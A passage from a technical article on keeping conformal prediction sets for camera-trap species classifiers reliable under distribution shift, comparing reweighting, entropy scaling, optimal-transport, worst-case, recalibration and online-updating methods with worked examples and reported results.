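where nₖ is the number of calibration images in group k and mₖ(t) is how many of them have a score of at most t. If a site is 70% forest and 30% grassland, a threshold that covers 87% of forest images and 97% of grassland images gives 90% overall.

One version computes λₖ separately for each image. Another averages λₖ over all the new images, so the group classifier only needs to estimate the overall mixture of groups accurately. A third version doesn't use groups. For each new image, it keeps the most similar calibration images, as measured by a network's features, and gives the closest ones the most weight.

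Wang and colleagues tested all three versions on ImageNet photographs from 26 groups of object classes, with a 95% coverage target and 100 simulated mixtures. The two versions with known groups reached the target for every mixture. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short for some mixtures, and using the threshold of the hardest group gave far too much coverage. The version without groups reached the target for most mixtures.

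This test was easier than a test at a new camera would be. The groups were different kinds of objects, so recognising the object nearly identified the group, and every test image came from a group with calibration images. A new camera has its own background, and a group classifier has to divide its probability among the known habitats even if the site resembles none of them.

### Images with no counterpart

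All these methods can only change how much each existing calibration image counts. Suppose 30% of the images at a new site show animals in snow, but no calibration image does. If the weights achieve 90% coverage for the other images but the sets cover only 60% of the snow images, overall coverage is 81%.

Capped weights sometimes reveal such a gap. In this example, a sufficiently flexible weight function would average about 0.7 over the old images, so the estimated lost mass would be about 30%. This would push even an 80% target above 100%, so every set would contain every species. A lost mass this large, or a very small effective sample size, is a reason not to trust the weighted threshold, and a project can compute both without labels.

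Good values of both measures are much weaker evidence that the weights work. A wire fence at the new site might make the classifier confuse foxes with dogs. If the features used by the weight function barely reflect the fence, the function treats these images as ordinary grassland. The weights stay close to 1 and the lost mass close to 0, but the prediction sets miss more foxes than before.

Covariate-shift weights also can't correct a change in which species a given image is likely to show. In the earlier example, nine out of ten blurred grey shapes were coyotes at the old sites, but only half are at the new one. Coyotes and wolves that look the same get the same weight, so wolves still make up only a tenth of the total weight of these images. Correcting this requires a separate density ratio for each species. Malz and colleagues faced the same problem with real and false signals, and concluded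 that these ratios can't be estimated properly without labels from the new data. They approximated them with a single ratio for both classes, because the shift probably affects both similarly. This assumption is doubtful for camera traps, because a snowy background may hide a white hare but make a dark boar easier to see.

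## Adjusting sets with unlabelled images or an assumed worst case

Density-ratio weights require learning how the new images differ from the old ones, which is difficult with photographs. A project can instead use only the probabilities the classifier assigns at the new site. Entropy scaling and optimal-transport weighting use unlabelled images to estimate how far the threshold should move. Worst-case sets move it far enough to allow for any shift up to a size the user assumes. In their basic forms, all three methods apply a single threshold to all images from the new site, so with the same classifier they differ only in where they set it.

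### Entropy scaling

The entropy of a prediction measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability:

h = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable, which gives log 182 = 5.2 for iWildCam's label list. The picture of the half-hidden deer from the first example has an entropy of 1.27, and the sharp coyote picture has at most 0.18.

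Kasa and colleagues found that datasets with higher average entropy also tend to have a lower average probability for the true label. They turned this pattern into a method called entropy scaled conformal prediction (ECP) and published the final version as *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Compute the probability cut-off from the labelled calibration images as usual.
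2. Run the classifier on the unlabelled images from the new site and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Take the 1 − α quantile of these entropies, which is the 90th percentile for a 90% target. If it is below 1, use 1 instead. This number is the factor u.
4. Multiply every probability at the new site by u, and include each label whose product reaches the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.05 and u is 1.8, ECP includes any label with a probability of at least 0.05/1.8 = 0.028. A quadratic version of ECP uses u² = 3.24 as the factor, which lowers the minimum to 0.015. Because the factor is never below 1, ECP can't make the sets smaller.

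ECP assumes that entropy rises by the right amount when the classifier gets worse, but no theorem guarantees this. The ideal factor is the old cut-off divided by the cut-off that the new site needs. Using test labels, Kasa and colleagues plotted this ratio against u and found that it grew roughly like a power of u, with an exponent between 1 and 2 for mild and moderate shifts and higher for the drawings in ImageNet-R. A project without labels can't tell which exponent applies to its site. On a set of satellite images, the linear version already covered 93% of images and the quadratic one 96%, while on iWildCam even the quadratic version stayed below 90%. The factor also depends on the unit of entropy, so a factor of 1.8 would become 2.6 with logarithms to base 2.

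ECP also does not compare entropy at the new site with entropy at familiar cameras, so a classifier that spreads its probability widely everywhere gets a large factor even if nothing has changed. Dividing the new site's entropy quantile by the same quantile at familiar cameras would be an obvious refinement, but Kasa and colleagues report no test of it.

Empty images cause the opposite problem. If the classifier confidently recognises 92% of a camera's images as empty, the 90th percentile of entropy comes from an empty image, so the factor is 1 however uncertain the classifier is about the animals. A project can avoid this by running a detector first and computing the entropy only on images with animals.

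### Updating the classifier as well

A second method from the same paper, EACP, adjusts the classifier to the new images before applying ECP. It processes the unlabelled images in batches (42 images each for iWildCam). For each batch, an existing procedure called ETA drops predictions that resemble earlier ones, gives the more confident predictions more weight, and changes the network slightly to lower their entropy. Lower entropy makes ECP's scaling factor smaller, which tends to keep the sets smaller.

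Updating the classifier helped greatly with artificial corruptions. For the most severe motion blur, coverage was 27% without correction, 68% with quadratic ECP and 89% with quadratic EACP. On iWildCam, however, updating raised the coverage of quadratic ECP by only one percentage point, and a simpler update called Tent lowered it from 89% to 85% while shrinking the sets from 5.7 labels to 3.4. Tent had made the classifier more confident without making it correspondingly more accurate.

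Neither method helps much when a classifier is confidently wrong. For example, a classifier labelled the hares in Wakayama as deer with a probability of at least 0.97. Even if "hare" gets a probability of 0.01, the prediction has low entropy, so if most images at the site are like this, the factor is 1 and ECP changes nothing. If other images raise the factor to 1.8, the scaled probability of "hare" is 0.018, or 0.032 with quadratic scaling, both still below the cut-off of 0.05. Updating the classifier makes the error worse, because it treats the confident prediction as reliable and pushes the probability of "deer" even closer to 1.

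ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, shows how far coverage can fall. With a network of that type, uncorrected sets included the correct label for 3% of the images. Quadratic ECP raised this to 27% and quadratic EACP to 30%.

### Weighting calibration images by optimal transport

Correia and Louizos use the fact that a classifier computes a score for every label, including the true one. The true label of an unlabelled image is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores, which are 0.54 and 0.97 for the half-hidden deer. The scores from many unlabelled images therefore limit the possible distributions of true-label scores at the new site.

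The method uses these limits to choose weights for the calibration images:

1. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration image.
2. For each unlabelled image from the new site, compute the scores of all labels and keep the lowest and the highest.
3. Start with equal weights on the calibration images, then change them gradually to reduce an upper bound on the total coverage gap.
4. Use the weighted 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold.

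The coverage gap is the difference between coverage under the calibration distribution and coverage at the new site. The total coverage gap averages this difference over all targets from 0% to 100%. To bound it, let F(s) be the weighted share of calibration scores that are at most s, and let G(s) be the unknown share of true scores at the new site. L(s) and H(s) are the shares for the lowest and highest scores there, so L ≥ G ≥ H. Then

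|F − G| ≤ |F − L| + (L − G) and |F − G| ≤ |F − H| + (G − H).

Averaging the two inequalities cancels the unknown G:

|F − G| ≤ ½ (|F − L| + |F − H| + L − H).

The method averages the right-hand side over the calibration scores and searches for the weights that minimize this average. It needs no assumption about whether the images, the species frequencies or both have changed.

The bound can be loose, though. Whenever F lies between L and H, the right-hand side is L − H. It then doesn't measure how close the calibration scores are to the true ones, so lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the actual gap. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that their method can reduce coverage, especially when there is little or no shift, and they recommend checking for a shift first.

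The version above is called (min, max), and the other version, (f, U), uses a narrower range. For the lower end, it draws a label for each image from the classifier's probabilities, as if they were exactly right, and takes that label's score. For the upper end, it draws the label with every label equally likely, as if the classifier's probabilities were uninformative. The average scores for the half-hidden deer are 0.67 at the lower end and 0.80 at the upper end.

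The ordering L ≥ G ≥ H always holds for (min, max) but can fail for (f, U). Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.6 on every image and is always right. All the true scores are then 0.4, but (f, U) draws some other label 40% of the time and gets a higher score, so its lower end is too high. Correia and Louizos found that the ordering usually held in practice. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the average (f, U) bound was above the actual gap for all 15 kinds of corruption.

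On iWildCam, the method needed few unlabelled images. With 300 calibration images, (f, U) reduced the total coverage gap from 14.5 percentage points to 8.3 using 30 unlabelled images and to 7.3 using 300. With 3,000 calibration images and 300 unlabelled images, the gap was 5.8 points. But the unlabelled images came from a pool of test cameras, so even 30 of them probably showed many different places. Thirty images from one burst would be far less informative.

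At a new site, it would be hard to choose which bound to use and how long to run the search. Correia and Louizos compared the bound above with a looser one based on the Wasserstein distance, an optimal transport measure of how far one distribution must move to become another. On iWildCam, the average coverage gap was 13.2 points without correction, 12.5 with the looser bound, and 8.4 with (min, max) or 7.3 with (f, U) under the bound above. Measuring these gaps requires test labels. On ImageNet-C, they ran the search for 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 steps, depending on the severity of the corruption. They describe the method as fairly robust to such settings but advise a longer search for a more severe shift, and a project team doesn't know how severe its shift is.

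The total coverage gap also includes targets that no survey would use, so weights that improve coverage at a 40% target can lower it without helping at 90%. Correia and Louizos also derived a bound for a single target, but it was too loose to work better than the bound on the total gap.

The model can also label the unlabelled images itself. In *Calibrating Without Labels*, Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025) estimate the threshold from these pseudo-labels, without images from the old sites. They report coverage comparable to that of a threshold based on true labels across more than 100 shifts. The model could still confidently label a hare as a deer, so the method probably shares ECP's weakness at sites like Wakayama.

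### Sets for an assumed worst case

If the unlabelled images can't reveal the size of the shift, the user can assume a maximum size and build sets that withstand it. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the size with two parameters:

- **ε** is the most that an ordinary image's score may change.
- **ρ** is the share of images whose scores may change by any amount.

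The first allows for small changes to many images, such as slightly dimmer light. The second allows for drastic changes to a few, such as frames with a wrong label. For a target of 1 − α, the threshold is

Q(1 − α + ρ) + ε,

where Q is the quantile of the calibration scores. The full method also makes a small adjustment for the number of calibration images.

The score in this method is −log p instead of 1 − p, so adding ε to the threshold divides the probability cut-off by e^ε. Suppose α = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.5. The method first takes the 92nd percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th. If that percentile corresponds to a probability of 0.04, the final cut-off is 0.04/e^0.5 ≈ 0.024.

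This is enough because 92% of the images have scores at or below the 92nd percentile. If every score rises by 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.5 keeps all of those images covered. An arbitrary change to 2% of the images can then lower coverage by at most two percentage points, to 90%. If ρ is as large as α, no finite threshold guarantees the target coverage.

ECP fits the same framework, because dividing the cut-off by 1.8 is the same as choosing ε = log 1.8 = 0.59 and ρ = 0. The sets would then have a guarantee if no true label's score rose by more than 0.59, but measuring entropy doesn't show whether that is true.

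In tests with artificial shifts, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to the images and changed a known share of the labels. They set ρ to that share and ε to twice the noise level, a multiple they chose because it worked. Neither number is known when a real camera moves, so on iWildCam they tried values of ε from 0 to 2 and of ρ from 0 to 0.02, and used the labels of the test images to measure coverage for each pair. The pairs that reached 90% coverage gave sets of about 7 of the 182 labels.

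All pairs with 90% coverage give essentially the same threshold, so 7 labels is what this classifier needs for 90% coverage at these cameras with a single threshold. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can find the right threshold. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, leaves estimating the parameters automatically to future work.

One way to choose ε and ρ is to use labelled images from other locations. Suppose the threshold at familiar cameras is a score of 2.5, and a project has nine further labelled locations that the classifier hasn't seen. For each, the project computes the threshold that would give 90% coverage there and subtracts 2.5. The difference is how large ε would have had to be at that location. If the eighth-smallest difference is 0.8, setting ε = 0.8 and ρ = 0 gives a threshold of 3.3. This is the multi-environment threshold for δ = 0.2, with the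 same guarantee, because subtracting 2.5 from every location's threshold and adding it back changes nothing.

The project could also set ρ from an estimate of how many images have wrong labels. For a shift to unfamiliar terrain or another continent, it would still have to choose both parameters by judgement. A table of set sizes for several values would at least show how much larger the sets become with more cautious choices.

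### Corrected results on iWildCam

Kasa and colleagues and Aolaritei and colleagues both used ready-made ResNet-50 networks for iWildCam, possibly the same one. Their results with a 90% target were:

| Method | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| ECP, linear | 84% | 3.8 |
| ECP, quadratic | 88% | 5.5 |
| EACP, linear | 84% | 3.7 |
| EACP, quadratic | 89% | 5.6 |
| Worst-case sets, tuned with test labels | 90% | about 7 |

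Quadratic ECP closed most of the gap between the uncorrected coverage of 84% and the target. Linear ECP may have had a small effect, although the reported figures apparently show none. Its sets were slightly smaller than the uncorrected ones, which averaged 3.9 labels. Since ECP can't shrink a set, the two figures probably come from different runs. In the run with Tent, the uncorrected sets averaged 3.5 labels, so linear ECP may have enlarged them slightly.

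Correia and Louizos tested more methods, using the classifier that they had trained from scratch. They also repeated the test with added label shift, for which they drew new label frequencies at random and resampled the images to match:

| Method | Natural shift | With added label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 79.6%, 24.4 labels | 82.5%, 20.8 labels |
| Density-ratio weights | 80.3%, 25.8 labels | 80.1%, 16.4 labels |
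| ECP, linear | 95.2%, 79.7 labels | 88.6%, 35.9 labels |
| Optimal transport, (min, max) | 85.2%, 37.5 labels | 83.1%, 22.1 labels |
| Optimal transport, (f, U) | 88.2%, 46.2 labels | 88.2%, 33.5 labels |
| Method of Gibbs and colleagues | 67.7%, 109.6 labels | 38.0%, 44.9 labels |
| Threshold from test labels | 90.0%, 51.6 labels | 90.2%, 43.7 labels |

Under the natural shift, (f, U) came closest to the target among the methods without test labels. It differed from (min, max), the other optimal-transport variant, by three points, which is about as much as either varied over ten random seeds. But (f, U) also had higher coverage than (min, max) at all three ImageNet-C severities tested, so its advantage is probably real.

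The method of Gibbs and colleagues performed worst by far. It computes a separate threshold for each image and guarantees coverage for a class of shifts that the user specifies in advance. Correia and Louizos used a very general class because they didn't know which class would describe a change of cameras. The resulting sets contained 60% of all labels on average and covered 67.7% of the images, only a little better than random sets of the same size. Correia and Louizos suggest that the chosen class fits iWildCam badly or that the very unequal label frequencies interfered with the calculation. The method is also slow. With 300 calibration images, it took 1.5 seconds per image, so the full iWildCam test set would take about 18 hours. With 1,000 calibration images, it took 30 seconds per image, so the full test set would take about 15 days.

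The added label shift didn't make the task harder on average. Uncorrected coverage rose by about three points, and the threshold from test labels gave smaller sets. Results varied more between seeds, with the standard deviation of uncorrected coverage rising from 3.1 to 8.2 points. ECP and (f, U) were almost equal in this test, at 88.6% and 88.2%.

### How far the rankings can be trusted

Linear ECP left coverage at 84% in the paper that introduced it but raised it from 79.6% to 95.2% in the second test, most likely because the classifiers differed. The second test's network, trained from scratch, had a very low cut-off and large sets even without correction, which suggests that it spread its probability over many classes. Its high entropy would give ECP a large scaling factor, whether or not the new cameras caused that entropy. A team that read only the first paper would choose quadratic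 scaling, which would have further enlarged the second classifier's already oversized sets.

It is also doubtful that both papers ran the same method. Correia and Louizos print a formula for ECP that multiplies the scores 1 − p by the factor, which would make the sets smaller, and omits the minus sign from the entropy. These may only be printing errors, since the reported sets grew. Their ImageNet-C results are harder to explain. At the highest severity, ECP covered 86.1% of images with 282 labels per set, but only 31.2% with 4.1 labels per set after label shift was added. Uncorrected sets had 29.8% coverage and 3.3 labels in both cases, so resampling the labels had hardly changed the classifier's probabilities, and the entropy factor should have stayed about the same too. The two runs probably computed the factor differently, so the evidence that ECP performs badly under label shift is weak.

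Set size doesn't help rank these methods either, because all of them except Gibbs and colleagues' method only move a single threshold. Under the natural shift, ECP overshot the target by five points, and (f, U) fell short by two. Which error is worse depends on whether extra reviewing time or missed species matters more for the survey.

Kasa and colleagues computed one entropy factor for the whole test set, and Correia and Louizos drew their unlabelled images from the pooled test data, so neither paper estimated a separate correction for each camera. A correction estimated from a single camera could adapt better to that camera, but it would depend on fewer and more similar images.

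A project with labelled images from several locations can compare linear ECP, quadratic ECP and (f, U) using its own classifier. It would treat each location that the classifier hasn't seen as a new site, apply each method with that location's labels hidden, and then use the labels to measure coverage there. A method that works on average but leaves a few locations at 70% coverage would be a poor choice for a survey that compares sites.

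## Labelling images from the new site

Entropy scaling and the other label-free corrections must infer the new site's scores indirectly, but a project that labels some of the site's images can measure them. Recalibration discards the old calibration images and uses the new scores to compute a threshold with the usual formula. If the labelled images are a random sample from the new site, the ordinary 90% guarantee applies there, no matter how much the site differs from the training locations.

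### Recalibrating the threshold

1. Keep the classifier fixed and group the site's images into bursts.
2. Draw bursts at random from the whole period of interest, and take one random image from each.
3. Have someone label these n images without seeing the classifier's output.
4. Compute the score of each true label. The new threshold is the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

The period in step 2 matters because the guarantee covers only images like those in the sample. A team processing a finished season can sample from all of it, and the threshold is then valid for that season's unsampled images.

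Taking one image per burst avoids labelling near-copies, but the 90% coverage then applies to a random image from a random new burst. A burst of 200 images of a grazing deer counts as much as a burst of three images of a passing fox. Researchers who want coverage over all images can weight each labelled image by the number of images in its burst.

Reviewers should not see the prediction sets in step 3 because they may skip images whose correct species is not listed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study the case in which a user can supply the true label only if it is in the set, in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*. Suppose the old sets miss the right species in 16 of 100 images, and the reviewer skips those 16. The other 84 true labels all have scores at or below the old threshold. The new threshold is the 77th smallest of these scores, so coverage falls from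 84% to about 77% instead of rising to 90%.

### A test at new clinics

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested recalibration on microscope images of tissue from five clinics. They cut the images into small patches and trained five networks to recognise tumours, using patches from clinics 1, 3 and 5. They built the prediction sets using the APS score and a threshold calculated from 1,000 patches.

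Coverage matched the target on further patches from the familiar clinics but fell short at the new ones, clinics 2 and 4. Recomputing the threshold on 1,000 images from the new clinics returned coverage to the target. The paper presents these results as curves averaged over the five networks and ten draws of calibration images, and doesn't state the size of the shortfall.

Coverage should also recover for camera traps, because randomly chosen images from a new site are exchangeable with the site's other images. Correia and Louizos's reference threshold also reached 90% coverage on iWildCam.

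The increase in set size does not carry over to camera traps. With only two labels, tumour and no tumour, recalibration can add at most one label to a set, whereas the reference sets on iWildCam contained 51.6 labels on average. The experiment also pooled the two new clinics, so it doesn't show whether one threshold suits both. The new calibration patches probably came from the same tissue slides as the test patches, which resembles calibrating on a sample of images from a finished season to predict the rest of that season more than it resembles predicting the next one.

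Tissue images also take less work to label, because an expert who outlines a tumour labels thousands of patches at once. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that recalibrating for every new domain could still be a very large burden. A survey with 50 cameras would need 50,000 labels to give each camera 1,000.

### How many labels a threshold needs

A useful threshold needs far fewer than 1,000 labels. The Beta distribution from the section on margins of error gives the likely coverage for a 90% target:

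| Independent labels | Threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28th smallest score | 5 points | 15% |
| 100 | 91st | 3 points | 6% |
| 300 | 271st | 1.7 points | under 1% |

With 30 labels, the threshold is the third-highest score, so a single wrong label can move it noticeably. A cautious project could use the highest of the 30 scores, which gives at least 90% coverage for about 96% of samples. With 100 labels, the 95th smallest score does so for about 94% of samples. Both choices produce larger sets, because coverage then averages 97% with 30 labels and 94% with 100. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) aims to reduce the variation between samples by adding unlabelled images to the calibration set.

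A hundred labels at each of 20 cameras still means 2,000 labels. Five labels per camera would be enough to set a shared threshold with good average coverage, but coverage at individual cameras could be far from 90%. Projects that also have labelled images from other locations can compromise by resizing with about 20 labels per site.

### Why uncertain images make a poor calibration sample

People who label images for training often choose the ones the classifier is least certain about, a strategy called active learning. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) reviewed 164 studies of active learning and machine learning in this field. They conclude that labels collected through active learning are unsuitable for validation, calibration or setting thresholds unless the project corrects for how the images were selected.

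Suppose the classifier is uncertain about 30% of a site's images and confident about the other 70%. A project labels only the uncertain cases and sets a threshold so that the prediction sets include the correct species for 90% of them. If the confident predictions are all correct, overall coverage is 97%, and the sets are larger than necessary. But at a site like Wakayama, a fifth of the confident predictions might be hares classified as deer, with almost no probability left for "hare". Coverage is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%. The project would not notice, because it never labels images the classifier is confident about.

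The correction is to give every kind of image a known, nonzero probability of selection and weight each label by one divided by that probability. For example, a project with 1,000 images could label half of the 300 uncertain ones and one in 20 of the 700 confident ones. The 150 uncertain labels get a weight of 2 and the 35 confident ones a weight of 20, which restores the original proportions. This is the weighted conformal prediction that Angelopoulos and Bates describe for covariate shift, except that the project knows the weights exactly and doesn't have to estimate them.

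These 185 labels are only about as useful for setting the threshold as 68 randomly chosen ones, according to the formula for effective sample size. Selecting uncertain images therefore makes sense mainly when the labels are for training.

### Threshold, training or final test

An expert who labels images for training has less time to label images for checking the result. McEwen and colleagues find that studies of active learning almost never count the labels needed for validation.

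The same labelled image can't be used for every step. As explained earlier, training on the calibration images makes the threshold too low. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, also rule out using the labels of those images to choose the score. Nor can the images used to set the threshold be used to test it. With 30 labels, the threshold covers 28 of the 30 by construction, or 93%, whether it covers 80% or 97% of the site's other images.

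In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) adapted medical image classifiers with up to 16 labelled images per class, which raised accuracy by 16.9 points on average. When they also used the same images to set the threshold, coverage fell below the target.

Their remedy is a form of full conformal prediction. For each new image and each candidate label, it adds the pair to the labelled images, refits the last layer of the classifier and checks whether the new pair's score is unusual compared with the others. Because the new image goes through the same fitting as the labelled ones, every labelled image can be used both to train the classifier and to set the threshold. In tasks with 4 to 19 classes, the prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than with the unadapted classifier. But with 182 classes and 42,791 images, the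 iWildCam test set would require nearly 7.8 million fits. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) reduces the computation by testing only a subset of the candidate labels.

For most projects, it is simpler to use the first 100 or so randomly chosen, labelled images to set the threshold. The project can then apply this threshold to its unlabelled images and count the labels in each prediction set, which requires no more labelling. If the sets average three labels, the classifier is probably good enough. If they average 50, the project should use the next images it labels for training, and it can need many of them. Fergus cites work in which active learning used 14,100 labelled images to match the best accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million. After retraining, the project can reuse the original 100 or so images to compute the new threshold, as long as it kept them out of the training.

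There is no fixed ratio for dividing the labels. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) derives the division that gives the shortest intervals for numerical predictions, and that division depends on properties of the model.

A final test on 100 randomly chosen, labelled images estimates coverage with a margin of error of about ±6 points. If the threshold came from a sound random sample of the same site, the test adds little, because the table above already gives the likely range of coverage. The test is much more useful for a threshold from entropy scaling or learned weights, because its coverage at the site is otherwise unknown.

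### How a fixed site changes

A threshold can become outdated even if nobody moves the camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* introduced StreamTrap, a March 2026 benchmark for recognition at fixed sites over time. It covers 546 cameras from 17 datasets, each with more than 1,000 images spanning at least six months. The benchmark divides each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days. A model may learn from the labels through one interval and must then classify images from the next.

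BioCLIP 2's accuracy without site-specific training, as mentioned earlier, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. On 20 cameras chosen to span the full range, the results were:

| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without fine-tuning | 75.8% |
| Naive fine-tuning on all past images | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on past images with the improved recipe | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe, with training images from every interval | 90.4% |

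Naive fine-tuning made the classifier much worse, partly because the two most common species make up about 71% of the images at an average camera, so the network learns little about the others. The improved recipe trains only a small set of added weights and uses a loss that compensates for unequal species counts. The last row is an upper bound because it uses labels from the future, which a working project doesn't have. The eight-point gap below it is largely due to changes in species and backgrounds between intervals.

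StreamTrap measured accuracy, not coverage, so it doesn't show how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. However, a larger share of hard species, or snow that raises the scores of every species, could lower coverage too, and the drop might not show up in accuracy. Suppose the sets include labels with a probability of at least 0.12. If the true label's probability drops from 0.15 to 0.05 on images that the classifier already got wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the sets no longer include the true labels for those images.

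Fine-tuning also changes the scores, so every update of the classifier requires a new threshold. Deciding when to update is difficult without labels. In StreamTrap, simple rules based on the classifier's confidence or on image features did about as well as guessing. A project could instead label ten random bursts a month and check how often the current sets contain the true label. If coverage is 90%, the sets would contain the true label for 84 or fewer of 100 bursts only about 4% of the time.

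### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that adjusts the sets after every label:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest set left out the true label and 0 if it included it. The target α stays fixed, while α(t) determines which quantile of the calibration scores serves as the threshold. The step size γ controls how fast the rule reacts. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments on stock-market volatility, because it kept α(t) fairly stable but still allowed it to follow changes.

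Suppose α and α(t) are both 0.10. After a miss, α(t+1) = 0.10 + 0.005 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.0955, so the next threshold is the 90.45% quantile instead of the 90%. After a hit, α(t+1) is 0.1005 and the threshold falls slightly. One miss lowers α(t) as much as nine hits raise it, so α(t) stays level only if one set in ten misses.

The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

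(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

With α(1) = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 labels but 93 points after 194, the number of images at the median iWildCam camera. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the bound to about 10 points for the same camera but makes the sets erratic. Three misses in a row would take α(t) from 0.10 to −0.035, and the next set would contain every species. A burst can easily cause this, so the rule should update only once per burst.

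The guarantee also concerns only the average over time. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues point out in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) that alternating between sets containing every label and empty sets in the right proportion would satisfy it too. Their method runs many copies of an updating rule, each for a limited time, and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done well. They tested it on ordinary and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, changing the severity of the corruption every 500 images. Over windows of 100 images, this method and a simpler one from the same paper kept coverage closer to 90% than earlier methods did, especially after sudden changes. In that experiment, though, the methods received the true label after every prediction.

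### Missing and delayed labels

If a person labels every image, prediction sets are unnecessary. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* makes this point about a mail-sorting centre that reads postcodes. A useful updating rule has to work with labels for only some of the images, or with labels that arrive late.

If a project labels each image with probability p, it can divide the step size by p and leave α(t) unchanged when an image has no label. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) gives this version of the rule. Labelling one image in ten turns a step size of 0.005 into 0.05, which produces the erratic sets described above. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) gives another rule for occasional labels that keeps long-run coverage on target.

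Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) went further in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* and never checked a set after issuing it. For each input, their method either returns a set or requests the label. On text prompts with 14 possible labels, it requested the label about 5% of the time. Its sets were larger than those of the Gibbs and Candès rule at similar coverage, but the difference was small considering that the older rule used every label. But the guarantee is loose, allowing coverage to fall 23 points below the chosen level with 8,584 prompts and 32 possible thresholds. Skalse, Pona and colleagues also prove that choosing which inputs to label, instead of drawing them at random at a fixed rate, can't improve this worst-case guarantee.

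Reviewers who work from the sets can still supply the feedback for the Gibbs and Candès rule, which only uses whether each set contained the right species. When a set doesn't contain it, they must record "none of these" instead of skipping the image. Otherwise the rule is updated only on sets that contained the right species, and it keeps shrinking them.

Delay weakens the guarantee as well. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ predictions splits the rule into τ separate sequences, each updated only once every τ predictions. With the same starting values, the bound becomes τ times as large. In the paper's simulations, the effect of a delay often depended on how long conditions persisted. A month-old label may still be informative about slowly growing vegetation, but not about a herd that stayed for a week.

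When many labels arrive together, applying the rule to each in turn can overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) averages each batch of labels into a single step. With γ = 0.005, a memory card that yields 50 labels with ten misses would lower α(t) by 0.025 in 50 separate steps, but by only 0.0005 in one averaged step. A team that collects its cards every few months would adapt either abruptly or hardly at all. The team would do better to draw a new random sample from each collection and recompute the threshold before processing the rest.

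## Rare species and species missing from the label list

A project that recomputes its threshold for every memory card can keep overall coverage at 90% and still miss most of its rarest animals, which may be the reason for the survey. Coverage for one species is the share of that species' images whose prediction set contains it. Macro-coverage is the plain average of these figures over all species, so a lynx photographed ten times counts as much as a deer photographed 800 times. The two averages can be far apart, as in this invented test:

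| Species | Images | Sets with the right species | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Fox | 150 | 129 | 86% |
| Badger | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Lynx | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All images | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Macro-coverage is (95 + 86 + 25 + 10)/4 = 54%. The sets meet their 90% target but leave out the lynx in nine of its ten images.

A network trained on few pictures of lynxes tends to give "lynx" a probability near zero even when the picture shows one, so a threshold shared by all species leaves "lynx" out of the prediction set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, warn that this can get worse over time. If a rare species looks like a common one and never appears in the sets, users confirm the common species, and the next round of training data has even fewer examples of the rare one.

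### A threshold for every species

The direct remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each species from that species' calibration images alone. A prediction set then includes "lynx" if the score for "lynx" is no higher than the lynx threshold. If new images of each species are exchangeable with its calibration images, every species reaches 90% coverage.

Setting a separate threshold for each species makes the prediction sets very large. With a 90% target, a species with fewer than nine calibration images has an infinite threshold, so it appears in every set. If 100 of iWildCam's 182 labels had fewer than nine calibration images, every set would contain at least 100 labels.

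Even nine camera-trap images of a species may not be enough for a guarantee, since they could all come from one burst. The argument for location-based thresholds implies that a guarantee for lynxes at a new location would need at least nine calibration locations that had recorded a lynx.

Ding and colleagues measured how large prediction sets become when each species has its own threshold, using two collections of photographs with many rare species. Pl@ntNet-300K has 1,081 plant species, and the 2018 version of iNaturalist has 8,142 species of plants and animals. With a 90% coverage target, the sets averaged 780 labels on Pl@ntNet and 7,430 on iNaturalist.

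### Dividing by how common a species is

LAC, the one-minus-probability score, usually gives the smallest sets for a given overall coverage, but macro-coverage rewards labels differently. In the invented test, covering one more deer image raises coverage for deer by an eighth of a percentage point, while covering one more lynx image raises coverage for lynxes by ten points. Ding and colleagues therefore divide each probability by the species' frequency:

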